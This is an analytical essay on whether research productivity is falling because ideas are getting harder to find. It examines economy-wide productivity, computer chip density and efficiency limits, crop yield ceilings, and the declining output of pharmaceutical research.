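Fort and colleagues claim that growth, not ideas, has become harder to find. They found that a 1% increase in a firm's research brought at least as large a percentage increase in patents at the end of their period as at the beginning. But their panel covers roughly the time since the late 1970s. Most of the fall in research productivity had already happened by then, with a drop of about 24-fold between the 1930s and the 1980s.

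The two studies are compatible for the years they both cover. The drag on firms' growth that Fort and colleagues found would lower research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it, even if inventors were as productive as ever. That drag could plausibly account for all of a 1.7-fold fall. Extending this explanation to the earlier 24-fold fall is much harder, because Fort and colleagues' panel contains no firms from those decades.

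According to the blog Nintil, Böing and Hünermund (2020) applied Bloom and colleagues' method outside the United States and found research productivity falling there too. This is evidence against explanations specific to American markets or universities, but it doesn't rule out problems that many countries share.

### Less able researchers and wasted research

Bloom and colleagues use pay to adjust for less able recruits, which works only if pay tracks ability closely. Guzey and colleagues doubt that it does. In 1976, while designing the first Apple computers in his spare time, Steve Wozniak earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard. The average man with a four-year degree earned $20,516, so the wage method counts Wozniak as 1.22 researchers. If many exceptional researchers were similarly underpaid, and later recruits were mostly ordinary researchers on ordinary pay, the effective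 number of researchers would have grown much more than their combined ability.

This error could account for only part of the measured decline. Even if wages captured none of the 37% to 53% fall in average ability that Ekerdt and Wu estimate, and all of that fall took place during the period Bloom and colleagues study, research productivity would still have fallen between 19-fold and 26-fold.

Some research may also serve to protect a firm's position. A dominant company can patent variations on its own product to block competitors, or buy technologies it never intends to use. This spending raises measured research effort but adds little to growth. If incumbents had shifted heavily toward defensive patents, the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth should have weakened, but Fort and colleagues found it fairly steady. Their result doesn't rule out defensive research, because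 a firm that blocks its rivals may grow faster while the economy does not. To explain the whole 23-fold rise in effort, however, defensive research would need to have grown from nothing to more than 95% of all research, which is not credible.

None of these corrections removes the fall in research productivity, but together they could make it much smaller. With the larger fall in ability, a λ of 0.5 and true growth in recent decades at twice the official rate, the 41-fold fall becomes about threefold. Each of these assumptions favors the critics, and no study establishes all three together. Still, the size of the fall, and therefore the value of β, is much less certain than its direction.

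### Harder ideas without stagnation

Crawford argues that even if Bloom and colleagues are right and β is 3.1, this doesn't imply stagnation. Crawford also criticises writers who treat declining research productivity and stagnation as the same thing. Rising research effort can offset the difficulty of finding ideas, and in the US it came fairly close to doing so for seventy years.

Research productivity is growth divided by research effort. Ideas raise TFP only when firms use them, so anything that hinders their use can lower research productivity. Crawford argues that if ideas have always been getting harder to find, a slowdown that began about fifty years ago needs some additional cause, and he suspects changes in scientific, corporate and legal institutions. The decade figures fit this suggestion to some extent, since research productivity fell fastest between the 1960s and the 1980s,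 but they don't show that institutions were responsible.

His argument depends on effort continuing to rise quickly. Research effort grew much faster than the population because rich countries devoted a growing share of their people and income to research. No country can raise that share forever, and once the share stops rising, effort can grow only about as fast as the workforce. With a β of 3.1 and effort growing by 1% a year, TFP growth would settle at about 0.3% a year. Growth could therefore nearly stop even if technology were still far below any ceiling.

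### Looking for a finite stock in the economy-wide figures

Jones's equation lets technology grow without limit at any β, so a β of 3.1 is not evidence that the stock of ideas is finite. A β that rises over time would be a sign of a ceiling, and the decade figures allow a rough test.

The β for a period is the logarithm of the fall in research productivity divided by the logarithm of the rise in TFP. Research productivity fell by a factor of 4.7 in the two decades before the 1980s and by a factor of 1.7 afterwards, and the logarithm of 4.7 is about 2.9 times that of 1.7. For β to have stayed the same, the logarithm of the rise in TFP would also have had to be about 2.9 times as large in the earlier period. On the straight line that Guzey and colleagues plot, it was only somewhat larger, perhaps by a third. β therefore seems to have fallen by about half after the 1980s, whereas a nearby ceiling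 would have made it rise.

The figures count even more strongly against the simplest exhaustion explanation, in which a ceiling on TFP caused the entire 41-fold fall. With an underlying β of zero, research productivity in the bounded equation is proportional to 1 − A/M, the gap between TFP and its ceiling as a share of the ceiling. If TFP rose 3.3-fold while that share shrank 41-fold, TFP must have reached 98% of its ceiling by the 2000s, and most of the fall would have come near the end of the period. Even if TFP had risen by only a tenth between the 1980s and the 2000s, research productivity should have fallen about sixfold over those years, but it fell only 1.7-fold.

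Neither test would detect a more distant ceiling, and an economy-wide index is a poor way to look for one. TFP growth is an average across industries, weighted by what people spend, and the weights change. Suppose half of spending goes on goods whose productivity rises by 4% a year and half on services whose productivity never rises, so TFP grows by 2%. If goods become so cheap that they take only a quarter of spending, TFP growth drops to 1%, although the researchers improving them are as successful as before. Measured β would rise even though no field was nearing exhaustion. Conversely, a new field could keep β steady while several old ones were nearly exhausted.

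Research productivity rose slightly from the 1980s to the 1990s because TFP growth recovered by more than research effort increased. A fixed stock of discoveries cannot refill, so either computing had opened a new field or something other than discovery raised TFP that decade. The TFP index doesn't show which. It also has no known maximum, since no law of physics specifies the most an economy can produce from a unit of labour and capital.

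## Computer chips

Measuring progress in computer chips avoids many of the problems with TFP because engineers can count the transistors on a chip. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and an advanced chip contains tens of billions. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, and the forecast became known as Moore's law. According to the encyclopedia article *Moore's law*, chip companies used the forecast to set their research targets, which helped it come true.

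### Counting the researchers behind Moore's law

Bloom and colleagues assume that transistor numbers grew at a constant 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, which is a doubling every two years with continuous compounding. Because they hold growth constant, the size of the fall in research productivity depends entirely on how much research effort rose. They set aside claims that Moore's law was already slowing, since slower growth would make the fall larger.

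To measure effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms from around the world and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided it by the wage of skilled workers. Many of these companies also do research unrelated to chips, so the researchers used patents to estimate the relevant share. Their narrow measure makes this adjustment for every firm. It excludes most of Intel's later research, because semiconductors fell from 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Their broad measure includes everything that specialist chip firms spend and adjusts only conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. Some versions also halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that focus on memory chips or on chips for cars and televisions.

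| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Average yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| Narrow, with the half weights | 11-fold | 5.6% |
| Broad, with the half weights | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% |
| Intel and AMD only, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% |

Nintil raises the possibility that the Intel figures show some companies getting worse at finding ideas, even though ideas are no scarcer. A simpler explanation is that Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research. The Intel-only calculation attributes the whole industry's progress that year to Intel's few researchers, so the 347-fold rise mostly reflects Intel's growth.

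Guzey and colleagues show that a few assumptions could remove the estimated rise in the research needed for a doubling. They start from the narrow 8-fold estimate. If half of semiconductor research now concerns other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is only fourfold. If the best people have also moved into software, so that the average chip researcher now produces a quarter as many ideas, there is no rise. If ageing, bureaucratic firms have also made research twice as hard, ideas must have become twice as easy to find. Guzey and colleagues present this as a hypothetical exercise and think it implausible that the research needed for a doubling stayed constant.

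Only the adjustment for solar cells and sensors corrects the count of people working on Moore's law. Less talented staff and slower companies would explain why each researcher achieves less, so they support the search-cost explanation of the fall in research productivity and don't show that there was no fall.

### A fast fall with a low β

Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year in chips and 5.1% a year in the whole economy. Yet Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of only 0.2 for chips, the lowest positive value among their cases, compared with 3.1 for the economy. Chips have a lower β because they improved much faster, and β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology, which for chips is about 7% divided by 35%.

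Each doubling of transistor numbers took only about 15% more research than the last. The industry achieved more than twenty doublings in 43 years, and these increases compounded to roughly 18-fold. TFP doubled less than twice between the 1930s and the 2000s, but with a β of 3.1, each doubling takes more than eight times as much research as the one before.

Research productivity in chips fell so far because research effort rose so fast. A β of 0.2 implies that if the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, transistor counts would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of about three-million-fold, and research productivity would have fallen only fourfold. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept adding researchers because almost every industry uses computers, so demand for better chips made the extra expense worthwhile. A shared timetable would have had a similar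 effect, since firms aiming to double transistor counts every two years must hire as many researchers as that takes.

The low β also depends on measuring progress by the number of transistors. A chip with a thousand times as many transistors is not a thousand times as useful to its owner. If usefulness rose only as the fourth root of the number of transistors, the β for usefulness would be 0.8.

### Smaller gains in density

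TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures many of the most advanced chips, has published its plans up to 2029. Its N2 process was due to reach mass production in its first products in 2026, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *TSMC, 2029'a kadarki yol haritasını açıkladı*. Its successor, A14, is slated for mass production in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026). The names are labels that no longer measure any part of the transistor, though they suggest sizes of 2 and 1.4 nanometres (billionths of a metre).

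A14 fits 23% more logic than N2 into the same area. At that pace, TSMC would need nearly seven years to double density, compared with two years under Moore's law. The columnist Yusuke Ohara (2026) writes in *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露！* that the A13 process, due in 2029, is A14 reduced by 3% in length and width. This cuts a chip's area by 6% and apparently doesn't make it faster. He calculates that a silicon wafer would yield 57 working chips of 20 by 30 millimetres instead of 53. From N2 to A13, density rises 1.3-fold in three years, compared with 2.8-fold under Moore's law.

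If research effort had merely stayed at its 2014 level, a drop in growth from 35% to about 10% a year would mean that research productivity had fallen another 3.4-fold, or about 60-fold since 1971. The comparison is rough because Bloom and colleagues counted transistors per chip, which companies can also increase by making chips larger.

TSMC is now reaching smaller targets on time, so the slowdown doesn't seem to come from engineers missing them. Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* that the company's A14 process is progressing faster than N2 did at the same stage of development.

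Even small gains in density rule out one version of the exhaustion explanation, in which a nearby ceiling on density caused the entire 18-fold fall in research productivity up to 2014. Under the bounded equation, the remaining gap would then have been one eighteenth of the ceiling. Density could have risen by only about another 6%, but the step from N2 to A14 alone is almost four times that.

Putting 23% more transistors on a wafer makes each one cheaper only if the cost of processing the wafer rises by less than 23%. Kevin Zhang, a TSMC executive, said the company's current lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, can still deliver enough improvement. DonanımHaber infers that TSMC is putting off the next generation of machines because they are very expensive and the company is already spending heavily on new factories. Density could therefore stop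 rising well before it reaches a physical limit, because further increases would not earn back the investment.

### New shapes and stacked chips

Chip makers have gone past apparent limits before by changing the transistor's shape. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is switched off, and leakage grew from about 0.01% of the power used in switching to about 10% as transistors shrank from 1,000 to 100 nanometres. In the early 2000s the industry's forecasters, who assumed transistors would stay flat, expected leakage to consume most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. Manufacturers then replaced the flat transistor with the FinFET, in which the gate, the electrode that controls the current, wraps around three sides of a raised fin. The FinFET leaks orders of magnitude less, and by 2014 one study put leakage at under 2% of the energy processors used.

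N2 goes further and surrounds the current's path with the gate on every side. To follow A14 and its variants, TSMC is working on a design called CFET, which stacks the two types of transistor that a circuit needs instead of placing them side by side. Ohara reports that TSMC has built the smallest working memory cell of this kind. TSMC also appears to be skipping an intermediate design, the forksheet, which saves little space and makes chips perform worse.

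A separate technique, advanced packaging, stacks finished chips or joins them side by side. This adds transistors to a processor without shrinking them and shortens the distance that data must travel. The shorter distance matters because moving data takes more energy than arithmetic. Sending one bit across a chip uses about four times as much energy as a calculation on 16-bit numbers, and fetching one bit from external memory uses about thirty times as much.

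### How far conventional transistors can still go

The distance between the gates of neighbouring transistors is a better guide to transistor size than the name of the manufacturing process. In the 3-nanometre generation, this distance is about 48 nanometres. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a study from the research group Epoch AI, compares a 2022 industry projection of 38 nanometres by 2037 with estimates of the physical limit. Those estimates put the narrowest workable gate at between 0.5 nanometres, the width of one repeating unit of a silicon crystal, and 3 nanometres. Because a transistor is usually about five times as wide as its gate, the spacing could shrink to between 2.5 and 15 nanometres.

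If transistors shrank equally in both directions, density could rise about 1.6-fold using the roadmap's figure, tenfold at 15 nanometres and about 370-fold at 2.5 nanometres. Today's chips could therefore be anywhere from less than 1% to about 60% of the way to the density ceiling. The roadmap forecasts what manufacturers will do by 2037, so its estimate may reflect cost and difficulty more than physics. None of these estimates includes stacking.

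Ho and colleagues also estimate how many calculations a conventional processor could ever perform per unit of energy. Each transistor switch requires a minimum amount of energy because erasing a bit of information always releases some heat, a result known as Landauer's principle. Switching reliably takes 10 to 100 times that minimum. They multiply the energy per switch by the number of transistors that a calculation must switch, which they estimate at 30 to 3,000 for numbers stored in 4 bits.

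Charging the wires takes additional energy, which depends on their length, their capacitance (how much charge they hold at a given voltage), and the square of the voltage. Capacitance per unit of length has not improved for at least 15 years. Processors run at roughly 0.7 volts, and estimates of the practical minimum range from 0.5 volts down to 0.2 or less. Lowering the voltage to 0.5 would halve the energy used in wires, and lowering it to 0.2 would cut that energy to a twelfth.

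Combining the ranges, Ho and colleagues estimate a ceiling about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023. The estimate is uncertain by about fivefold in either direction, so the true figure could easily be 40 or 1,000. The date at which chips would reach the ceiling is less uncertain. The efficiency of graphics processors such as the H100 has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate it would rise 40-fold in about 15 years, 207-fold in 21 and 1,000-fold in 27.

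On the central estimate, the H100 was at half a percent of its ceiling, which adds only 0.005 to β in the bounded equation. Yet the energy efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, and only every 2.7 years afterwards. Getting closer to this ceiling can't explain that slowdown, which began when processors were even further from it.

### Whether a new measure escapes the ceiling

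As density gains shrink, chip designers are relying more on specialisation. A general-purpose processor uses much of its circuitry to control which operations run next. Graphics processors and Google's even more specialised AI chips share control circuitry among many arithmetic units, so they do more calculations per transistor but are useful for fewer tasks.

These savings are limited. Ho and colleagues estimate that a bare circuit for multiplying 16-bit numbers needs about 4,800 transistors. The H100 has about 148,000 for each such operation it performs per clock cycle, and probably uses at least a third of them for that operation. Reducing that third to the bare circuit would cut its transistor count by about a factor of ten, but designers can do this only once.

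Another gain comes from using less precise numbers, which work well for many AI systems. Multiplying 4-bit numbers takes about a sixteenth of the energy of multiplying 16-bit ones, and the same transistors can perform sixteen times as many operations. Part of this gain comes from changing what counts as an operation, and it is limited because no number can have fewer than one bit. The 207-fold estimate already includes the saving on control circuitry, because Ho and colleagues assume a chip with little of it. It leaves out the gain from lower precision, because they convert their 4-bit ceiling to 16-bit operations before comparing it with the H100.

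Performance per dollar has more room to improve than energy efficiency, but it also has a ceiling if electricity prices stay constant. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and five years of electricity to run it cost about $3,000. If the chip became free, the cost of its computing would fall 11-fold, with no improvement in the technology. Some of that saving could come from competition reducing manufacturers' profit margins. Beyond it, performance per dollar could rise only through cheaper electricity or better energy efficiency. At constant electricity prices and 16-bit precision, a free chip and the remaining gains in energy efficiency would together raise performance per dollar a little over 2,000-fold. Better AI algorithms can get more out of each calculation, but they don't change what the chip can do.

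Other kinds of hardware could exceed this limit. Ho and colleagues leave out analog and optical processors, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible designs. A reversible processor recovers most of the energy stored in its transistors instead of losing it as heat, and Landauer's minimum doesn't apply to operations that erase no information. Engineers would have to redesign the circuits substantially, and reversible designs have proved very hard to combine with ordinary digital chips.

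## Crop yields

Scientists can estimate a ceiling on crop yields without looking at past growth, because a field cannot store more energy in grain than it receives as sunlight. Economists have measured research productivity for four American crops. Comparing the two estimates shows how much of a measured fall in research productivity could come from yields nearing a biological limit.

### Four American crops

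Bloom and colleagues studied corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, whose average US yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. They measured research output by the growth rate of the average yield over the following five years, after smoothing out swings caused mostly by weather. They measured research effort by public and private US research spending on each crop, adjusted for wages as in their other cases.

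The narrow measure of research effort covers only the breeding and genetic modification of seeds. The broad measure adds research on protecting crops, such as herbicides and pesticides. Neither includes research on machinery, farm management or what happens after the harvest.

| Crop | Research counted | Rise in effort, 1969–2009 | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
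| Corn | Narrow | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn | Broad | 5.3-fold | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Soybeans | Narrow | 23-fold | −7.3% | 6.3 |
| Soybeans | Broad | 7.3-fold | −4.4% | 3.8 |
| Cotton | Narrow | 11-fold | −3.4% | 2.5 |
| Cotton | Broad | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| Wheat | Narrow | 6.1-fold | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Wheat | Broad | 2.0-fold | −3.3% | 3.7 |

Most of these values are higher than the 3.1 for the whole economy. With a β of 4.5, the next doubling of corn yields would take about 23 times as much research as the last one, and with a β of 7.2 it would take nearly 150 times as much.

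Cotton is the exception on the broad measure, with effort and research productivity both rising about 1.7-fold, so cotton yields must have been growing nearly three times as fast in 2009 as in 1969. The narrow measure uses the same yields, but effort rose so much more that research productivity fell. The broad measure is probably fairer, since killing weeds and insects raises yields whatever seed the farmer plants.

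Over the same years, yield growth more than halved for corn and nearly halved for wheat. The economist Petra Moser cites a similar slowdown for major US crops in general, from 1.81% a year between 1936 and 1990 to 1.17% between 1990 and 2009. According to Breakthrough Journal's *Are U.S. Crop Yields Declining?*, corn yields rose by 117 kilograms per hectare a year between 1961 and 2025, but by only 16 a year in the last ten of those years. A few bad harvests can distort a ten-year trend, so the ten-year figure is weak evidence of a lasting change.

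Counting progress in percentages accounts for a β of only 1, which leaves most of the fall in corn, soybeans and wheat to explain.

### Research that only keeps yields from falling

Pests and diseases evolve, so breeders have to replace resistant varieties just to maintain yields. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues do not account for this, or for the decades research takes to reach most farms. Agricultural economists usually assume that a year's research has no effect at first, has its largest effect many years later, and stops contributing after 35 to 50 years. Under these assumptions, if spending stays constant, all research eventually goes toward maintaining productivity, which stops growing.

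Because pests keep evolving, the research needed to maintain yields could make research productivity fall even if discoveries were plentiful and researchers had little to learn. AI researchers would face the same problem. But Alston and Pardey's model also implies that steady growth needs ever more research, which is what Bloom and colleagues found. Alston and Pardey accept that growth per unit of research has fallen, and write that they would have "much less quarrel" with a paper that asked only whether exponential growth was getting harder to achieve.

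Alston and Pardey base their own estimate on a count of wheat varieties. American farmers grew 33 named varieties in 1919 and 186 in 2019. About four new varieties a year came into use in the 1920s, and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. The number of wheat-breeding scientists has stayed near 200 since 1970. Alston and Pardey divide the number of new varieties by accumulated research spending, weighted to allow for the delay between spending and results. By this measure, research productivity fell until the early 1990s, levelled off, and has risen since about 2000.

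Counts of varieties have the same weakness as counts of patents, because a new variety may be only slightly better than the old one. Farmers also replace varieties sooner than they used to. The average age of the wheat varieties in American fields fell from 36 years in 1919 to 9 in 2019, which could mean that breeders are doing better work or that their varieties go out of date faster.

Research productivity measured by yields still falls after allowing for the delay between research and its effect on yields. Alston and Pardey's measure of accumulated wheat research rose almost fivefold between 1970 and 2017, while Bloom and colleagues' broad measure rose twofold over a slightly shorter period. Since the growth of wheat yields slowed, the larger rise in research effort implies a larger fall in productivity.

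### The most a field could yield

Plant scientists calculate a crop's potential yield by multiplying four quantities: the sunlight that falls on the field during the season, the share the leaves intercept, the share of intercepted energy the plant turns into biomass, and the share of biomass that ends up as grain, called the harvest index. According to *Recent advances in understanding photosynthesis*, modern varieties intercept up to 80–90% of the light and have a harvest index of about 0.6. Both seem close to their biological limits. The Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding varieties in the second half of the twentieth century, raised potential yields mainly by increasing the harvest index.

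Photosynthesis has more room to improve. According to the review *Here comes the sun*, only about half of the energy in sunlight is at wavelengths that plants can use. Plants lose more through reflection, heat and their own respiration, which leaves a theoretical maximum efficiency of about 5%.

The maximum share of sunlight's energy that a crop can convert into biomass depends on the type of plant. Wheat, soybeans and rice are C3 plants, in which the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide often binds oxygen instead, which wastes energy through a process called photorespiration. Corn is a C4 plant and largely avoids this by concentrating carbon dioxide around the enzyme. *Coordination of carbon assimilation, allocation, and utilization for systemic improvement* gives theoretical maxima of 4.6% for C3 plants and 6% for C4 plants. Under favourable conditions, today's C3 and C4 crops convert only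 about 2% and 3%, according to *Improving crop yield potential*.

These figures give a rough ceiling in tonnes. *Agronomic management drives the wheat yield plateau in high-yielding environments* (Silva, Rijk and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of Dutch wheat in which sunlight beyond 2,600 megajoules per square metre over a season brought no further yield. If the leaves intercept 90% of that 2,600 and convert 4.6% of what they intercept, the plants store 108 megajoules. Dry plant matter contains about 17.5 megajoules per kilogram, so this makes 6.2 kilograms of biomass, of which 3.7 are grain. That is 37 tonnes per hectare, or 43 at the moisture content at which farmers sell grain. For corn with the same sunlight and the same share of biomass in grain, the ceiling is 57 tonnes per hectare at sale moisture.

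| Tonnes per hectare | Corn | Wheat |
|---|---|---|
| Average on farms | 11 (United States, 2023) | 8.5 (Flevoland, the Netherlands) |
| Calculated yield at today's efficiency of 3% or 2% | 28 | 19 |
| Record harvest | 39 (Virginia, 2023) | 18 (England, 2022) |
| Calculated yield at the theoretical efficiency of 6% or 4.6% | 57 | 43 |

The corn record comes from the National Corn Growers Association's yearly contest, and the wheat record from Guinness World Records. Growers can choose their best land for a record attempt and spend more on it than an ordinary crop would earn back, so the records show what existing varieties can yield, not what farms could profitably achieve. The record corn crop must have converted more than 4% of the sunlight it received, or received much more sunlight than the calculation assumes.

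American corn yields are about a fifth of the theoretical ceiling. In the bounded equation, the ceiling contributes about 0.24 to β at that level, while the measured β for corn is between 4.5 and 7.2. American wheat yields were even further from the limit, at less than 3.4 tonnes per hectare in 2015. Approaching the ceiling therefore explains almost none of the fall in research productivity.

A ceiling on the harvest index, one route to higher yields, could explain much more. If the highest practical harvest index were 0.65, a crop at 0.6 would be at 92% of that limit, and the ceiling would add about 12 to the β of any research that aimed only at raising the index. Yields kept rising, so breeders and farmers must also have found gains elsewhere. Still, breeders may well have used up most of one good source of improvement while yields remained far below the limit set by sunlight.

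### Wheat stopped improving on European farms

Wheat yields in northwest Europe rose by about 120 kilograms per hectare a year from 1961 until the mid-1990s, then stopped rising. Silva and colleagues put the plateau at 7.4 tonnes per hectare for the region, 8.7 in the Netherlands, 7.9 in the UK, 7.7 in Germany and 7.3 in France. Breeders kept producing better varieties, even though yields had levelled off as one would expect at a ceiling.

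Silva and colleagues examined official Dutch trials, which grow each variety under near-ideal conditions. Yields in the trials rose from about 8 tonnes per hectare in 1972 to 12 after 2010. Between 1994 and 2016, better varieties still added 74–84 kilograms per hectare a year. The researchers also simulated one modern variety under each year's actual weather and found that changes in climate and carbon dioxide added another 26–60 kilograms a year. Farm yields rose by 67–114 kilograms a year less than the two gains combined, a shortfall that Silva and colleagues attribute to farm management.

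They estimated this effect by subtraction rather than measuring it directly, so it includes any error in the other two estimates. They also had too little data to allow for interactions, such as a new variety that does well only with intensive care.

However, a comparison of individual fields supports their conclusion. In 141 cases from Flevoland, a fertile Dutch province, simulated potential yields averaged 11.4 tonnes per hectare, while farmers harvested an average of 8.5. Shortages of water and nitrogen accounted for only about 0.6 tonnes of the gap, and other limits on management accounted for the remaining 2.3.

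Climate seems to have done more harm in France. Brisson and colleagues (2010), in *Why are wheat yields stagnating in Europe?*, found that French breeding gains had not declined, but that climate change had partly cancelled them since 1990, through drought during stem growth and heat during grain filling. *A study of genetic progress due to selection* reports that yields in French variety trials stagnated much as they did on farms. After a correction for the effects of individual years, breeding gains reappeared, at 65–137 kilograms per hectare a year under intensive farming. This is good evidence against a genetic ceiling, although the correction removes everything that varied between years, not only climate.

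Other French evidence looks more like a ceiling. Growth in wheat yields peaked around 1981 and then declined steadily to about zero in 2010, according to *Comparison of Statistical Models for Analyzing Wheat Yield Time Series*. *Yield trends, variability and stagnation analysis of major crops in France* lists three signs that a crop has reached its physiological limit: the highest yields stop rising, harvests vary more from year to year, and stagnation is more common where yields are already high. Among the stagnating crops, only winter wheat shows all three.

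The same signs might appear if farmers had reached the most they could profitably grow. Growing conditions and costs can set that limit well below the biological one. *Impacts of G x E x M on Nitrogen Use Efficiency* describes several such pressures: laws that withdraw pesticides, limits on chemical use, and costs that have risen faster than grain prices. The variety trials are stronger evidence than the three signs because they directly test whether newer wheat can yield more.

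Applying Bloom and colleagues' method to Dutch or French farms after the mid-1990s would show research productivity falling to almost zero, as it would at a ceiling, even though breeders were still improving the wheat. Average farm yields depend on how much farmers use new varieties as well as on how good those varieties are. Fort and colleagues' distinction between finding ideas and turning them into growth applies here too.

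### Changing how plants use light

None of the Green Revolution's gains came from deliberate changes to photosynthesis, according to *Barley's Second Spring as a Model Organism for Chloroplast Research*. The earlier fall in research productivity is therefore weak evidence of how hard such changes will be. Some of them would bring crops closer to the existing theoretical maximum. For example, leaves in bright sun protect themselves by releasing excess energy as heat, and they are slow to stop when a cloud passes. A plant that stopped sooner would waste less light. *Natural genetic variation in photosynthesis* points to another source of gains, the existing differences in efficiency between plants.

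Other changes would raise the maximum yield itself. *Coordination of carbon assimilation* lists photorespiration bypasses among the near-term prospects and converting C3 crops into C4 crops among the long-term ones. It describes the results so far as promising but limited in the field. A bypass lets a plant recycle the by-product of photorespiration using less energy. If wheat reached the efficiency limit of a C4 plant, its calculated ceiling would rise from 43 to 57 tonnes per hectare. The gain would be smaller in a cool climate, where C3 plants lose less to photorespiration.

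A 2026 review, *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications*, also covers ways of fixing carbon that do not exist in nature, and cites an estimated maximum efficiency of 12%. That figure counts energy stored as glucose before the plant spends some of it on growth and respiration, so it isn't directly comparable with 4.6%. The review also cites an estimate that a 0.1-fold increase in efficiency would raise yields by 50%. This looks wrong if it means a 10% increase, because yield is proportional to efficiency when the other three quantities stay the same.

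The estimated distance to the ceiling depends on which of these changes one allows. Flevoland's farms are at 75% of the simulated potential of existing wheat, which would add 2.9 to β. They are at 45% of the calculated limit at today's photosynthetic efficiency, which would add 0.8, and at 20% of the limit at the C3 maximum, which would add 0.24. In Silva and colleagues' simulations, each additional part per million of carbon dioxide went with 29–35 more kilograms of potential wheat yield per hectare, so part of the rise in the ceiling since 1972 required no crop research.

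## New medicines

A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research produced about a hundred times as many new drugs in 1950 as in 2010, so the number of drugs per billion dollars halved about every nine years. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* reviews this trend, which he and his colleagues first described in 2012. They named it Eroom's Law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. The decline stopped around 2010, and the number of drugs approved each year has roughly doubled since.

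### Counting drugs

Scannell and his colleagues divided the number of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by the industry's research spending. A drug counts as new if the FDA has never before approved its active ingredient. By 2010 companies were spending an average of $2.17 billion per new drug, including the cost of failures, according to the Soft Machines blog post *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*. A hundredfold fall in new drugs per dollar between 1950 and 2010 would put the 1950 average at about $22 million. The post extends the trend to 2329, when a single drug would cost more than the world's total output, but describes this extrapolation as ludicrous.

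Drug approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until 2010, so research productivity fell because spending rose. Rising research effort also explains most of the fall in research productivity across the US economy. Approvals are a crude measure of output. Scannell points out that most new drugs offer marginal gains, while the mRNA vaccines against COVID allowed billions of people to return to normal life. The usual counts exclude vaccines because a separate FDA centre approves them.

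Bloom and colleagues applied their wage-adjusted measure of research effort to these approvals from 1970 on. The effective number of researchers rose ninefold. Research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but by 2014 it was only fivefold below its 1970 level. A halving every nine years would have produced a 17-fold fall by 2007. Part of the difference is probably because wages rose faster than prices, so each inflation-adjusted dollar bought less of a researcher's time.

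For drugs, Bloom and colleagues counted approvals instead of percentage growth, so the same number of approvals each year counts as constant output. Measuring progress in percentages therefore can't explain the fall in research productivity. In Jones's equation, a falling number of drugs per researcher means that φ is negative, unless researchers duplicate each other's work.

Drug companies often duplicate each other's work. In one week of November 2026, the FDA approved two drugs for the same muscle disease that both act on an immune protein called C5, although doctors already had several such drugs, according to Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026). Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that approvals rose about 1.8-fold between 1970 and 2014. If λ were 0.2, the average published estimate, a ninefold rise in researchers should have raised approvals only about 1.6-fold, and the fall in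 research productivity would disappear. With a λ of 0.75, productivity would still have fallen almost threefold.

### Years of life saved

Because approvals don't show how much a drug helps, Bloom and colleagues also measured progress against particular diseases:

years of life saved per person = share of deaths due to the disease × years lost by someone who dies of it × percentage fall in the disease's death rate

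If cancer causes 25% of deaths and each of those deaths shortens a life by 20 years, a 1% fall in cancer mortality saves 0.05 years per person, or 50 years per thousand people. Bloom and colleagues treat a constant number of years saved as constant output because life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. In the United States it has risen by about 1.8 years a decade since 1950.

Few records divide research spending by disease, so they counted medical publications on each one, and separately counted only publications that reported clinical trials.

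| Disease | Research counted | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | Publications | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | Trials | 14-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Publications | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Trials | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Publications | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold |
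| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Trials | 24-fold | 25-fold |

The fall was uneven. Annual gains against cancer grew to more than 100 years of life per thousand people around 1990, then shrank to about 60 in the 2000s. Research productivity for cancer rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. For heart disease, the gains rose and fell several times with no overall trend. If researchers were simply using up the easiest discoveries first, we would expect a decline from the start.

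Bloom and colleagues measured cancer survival by the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, which may partly explain the shape of their series. Screening can raise that share without lengthening anyone's life, because earlier diagnosis starts the five-year count sooner. If screening spread quickly and then levelled off, it would temporarily inflate the apparent gains.

The formula also has a ceiling for each disease, since research can't save more lives than the disease takes. If heart disease falls from 40% of deaths to 20%, cutting its death rate by another tenth saves about half as many years of life as the same cut would have before. Measured research productivity would then halve, even if researchers were as good as ever at reducing the death rate.

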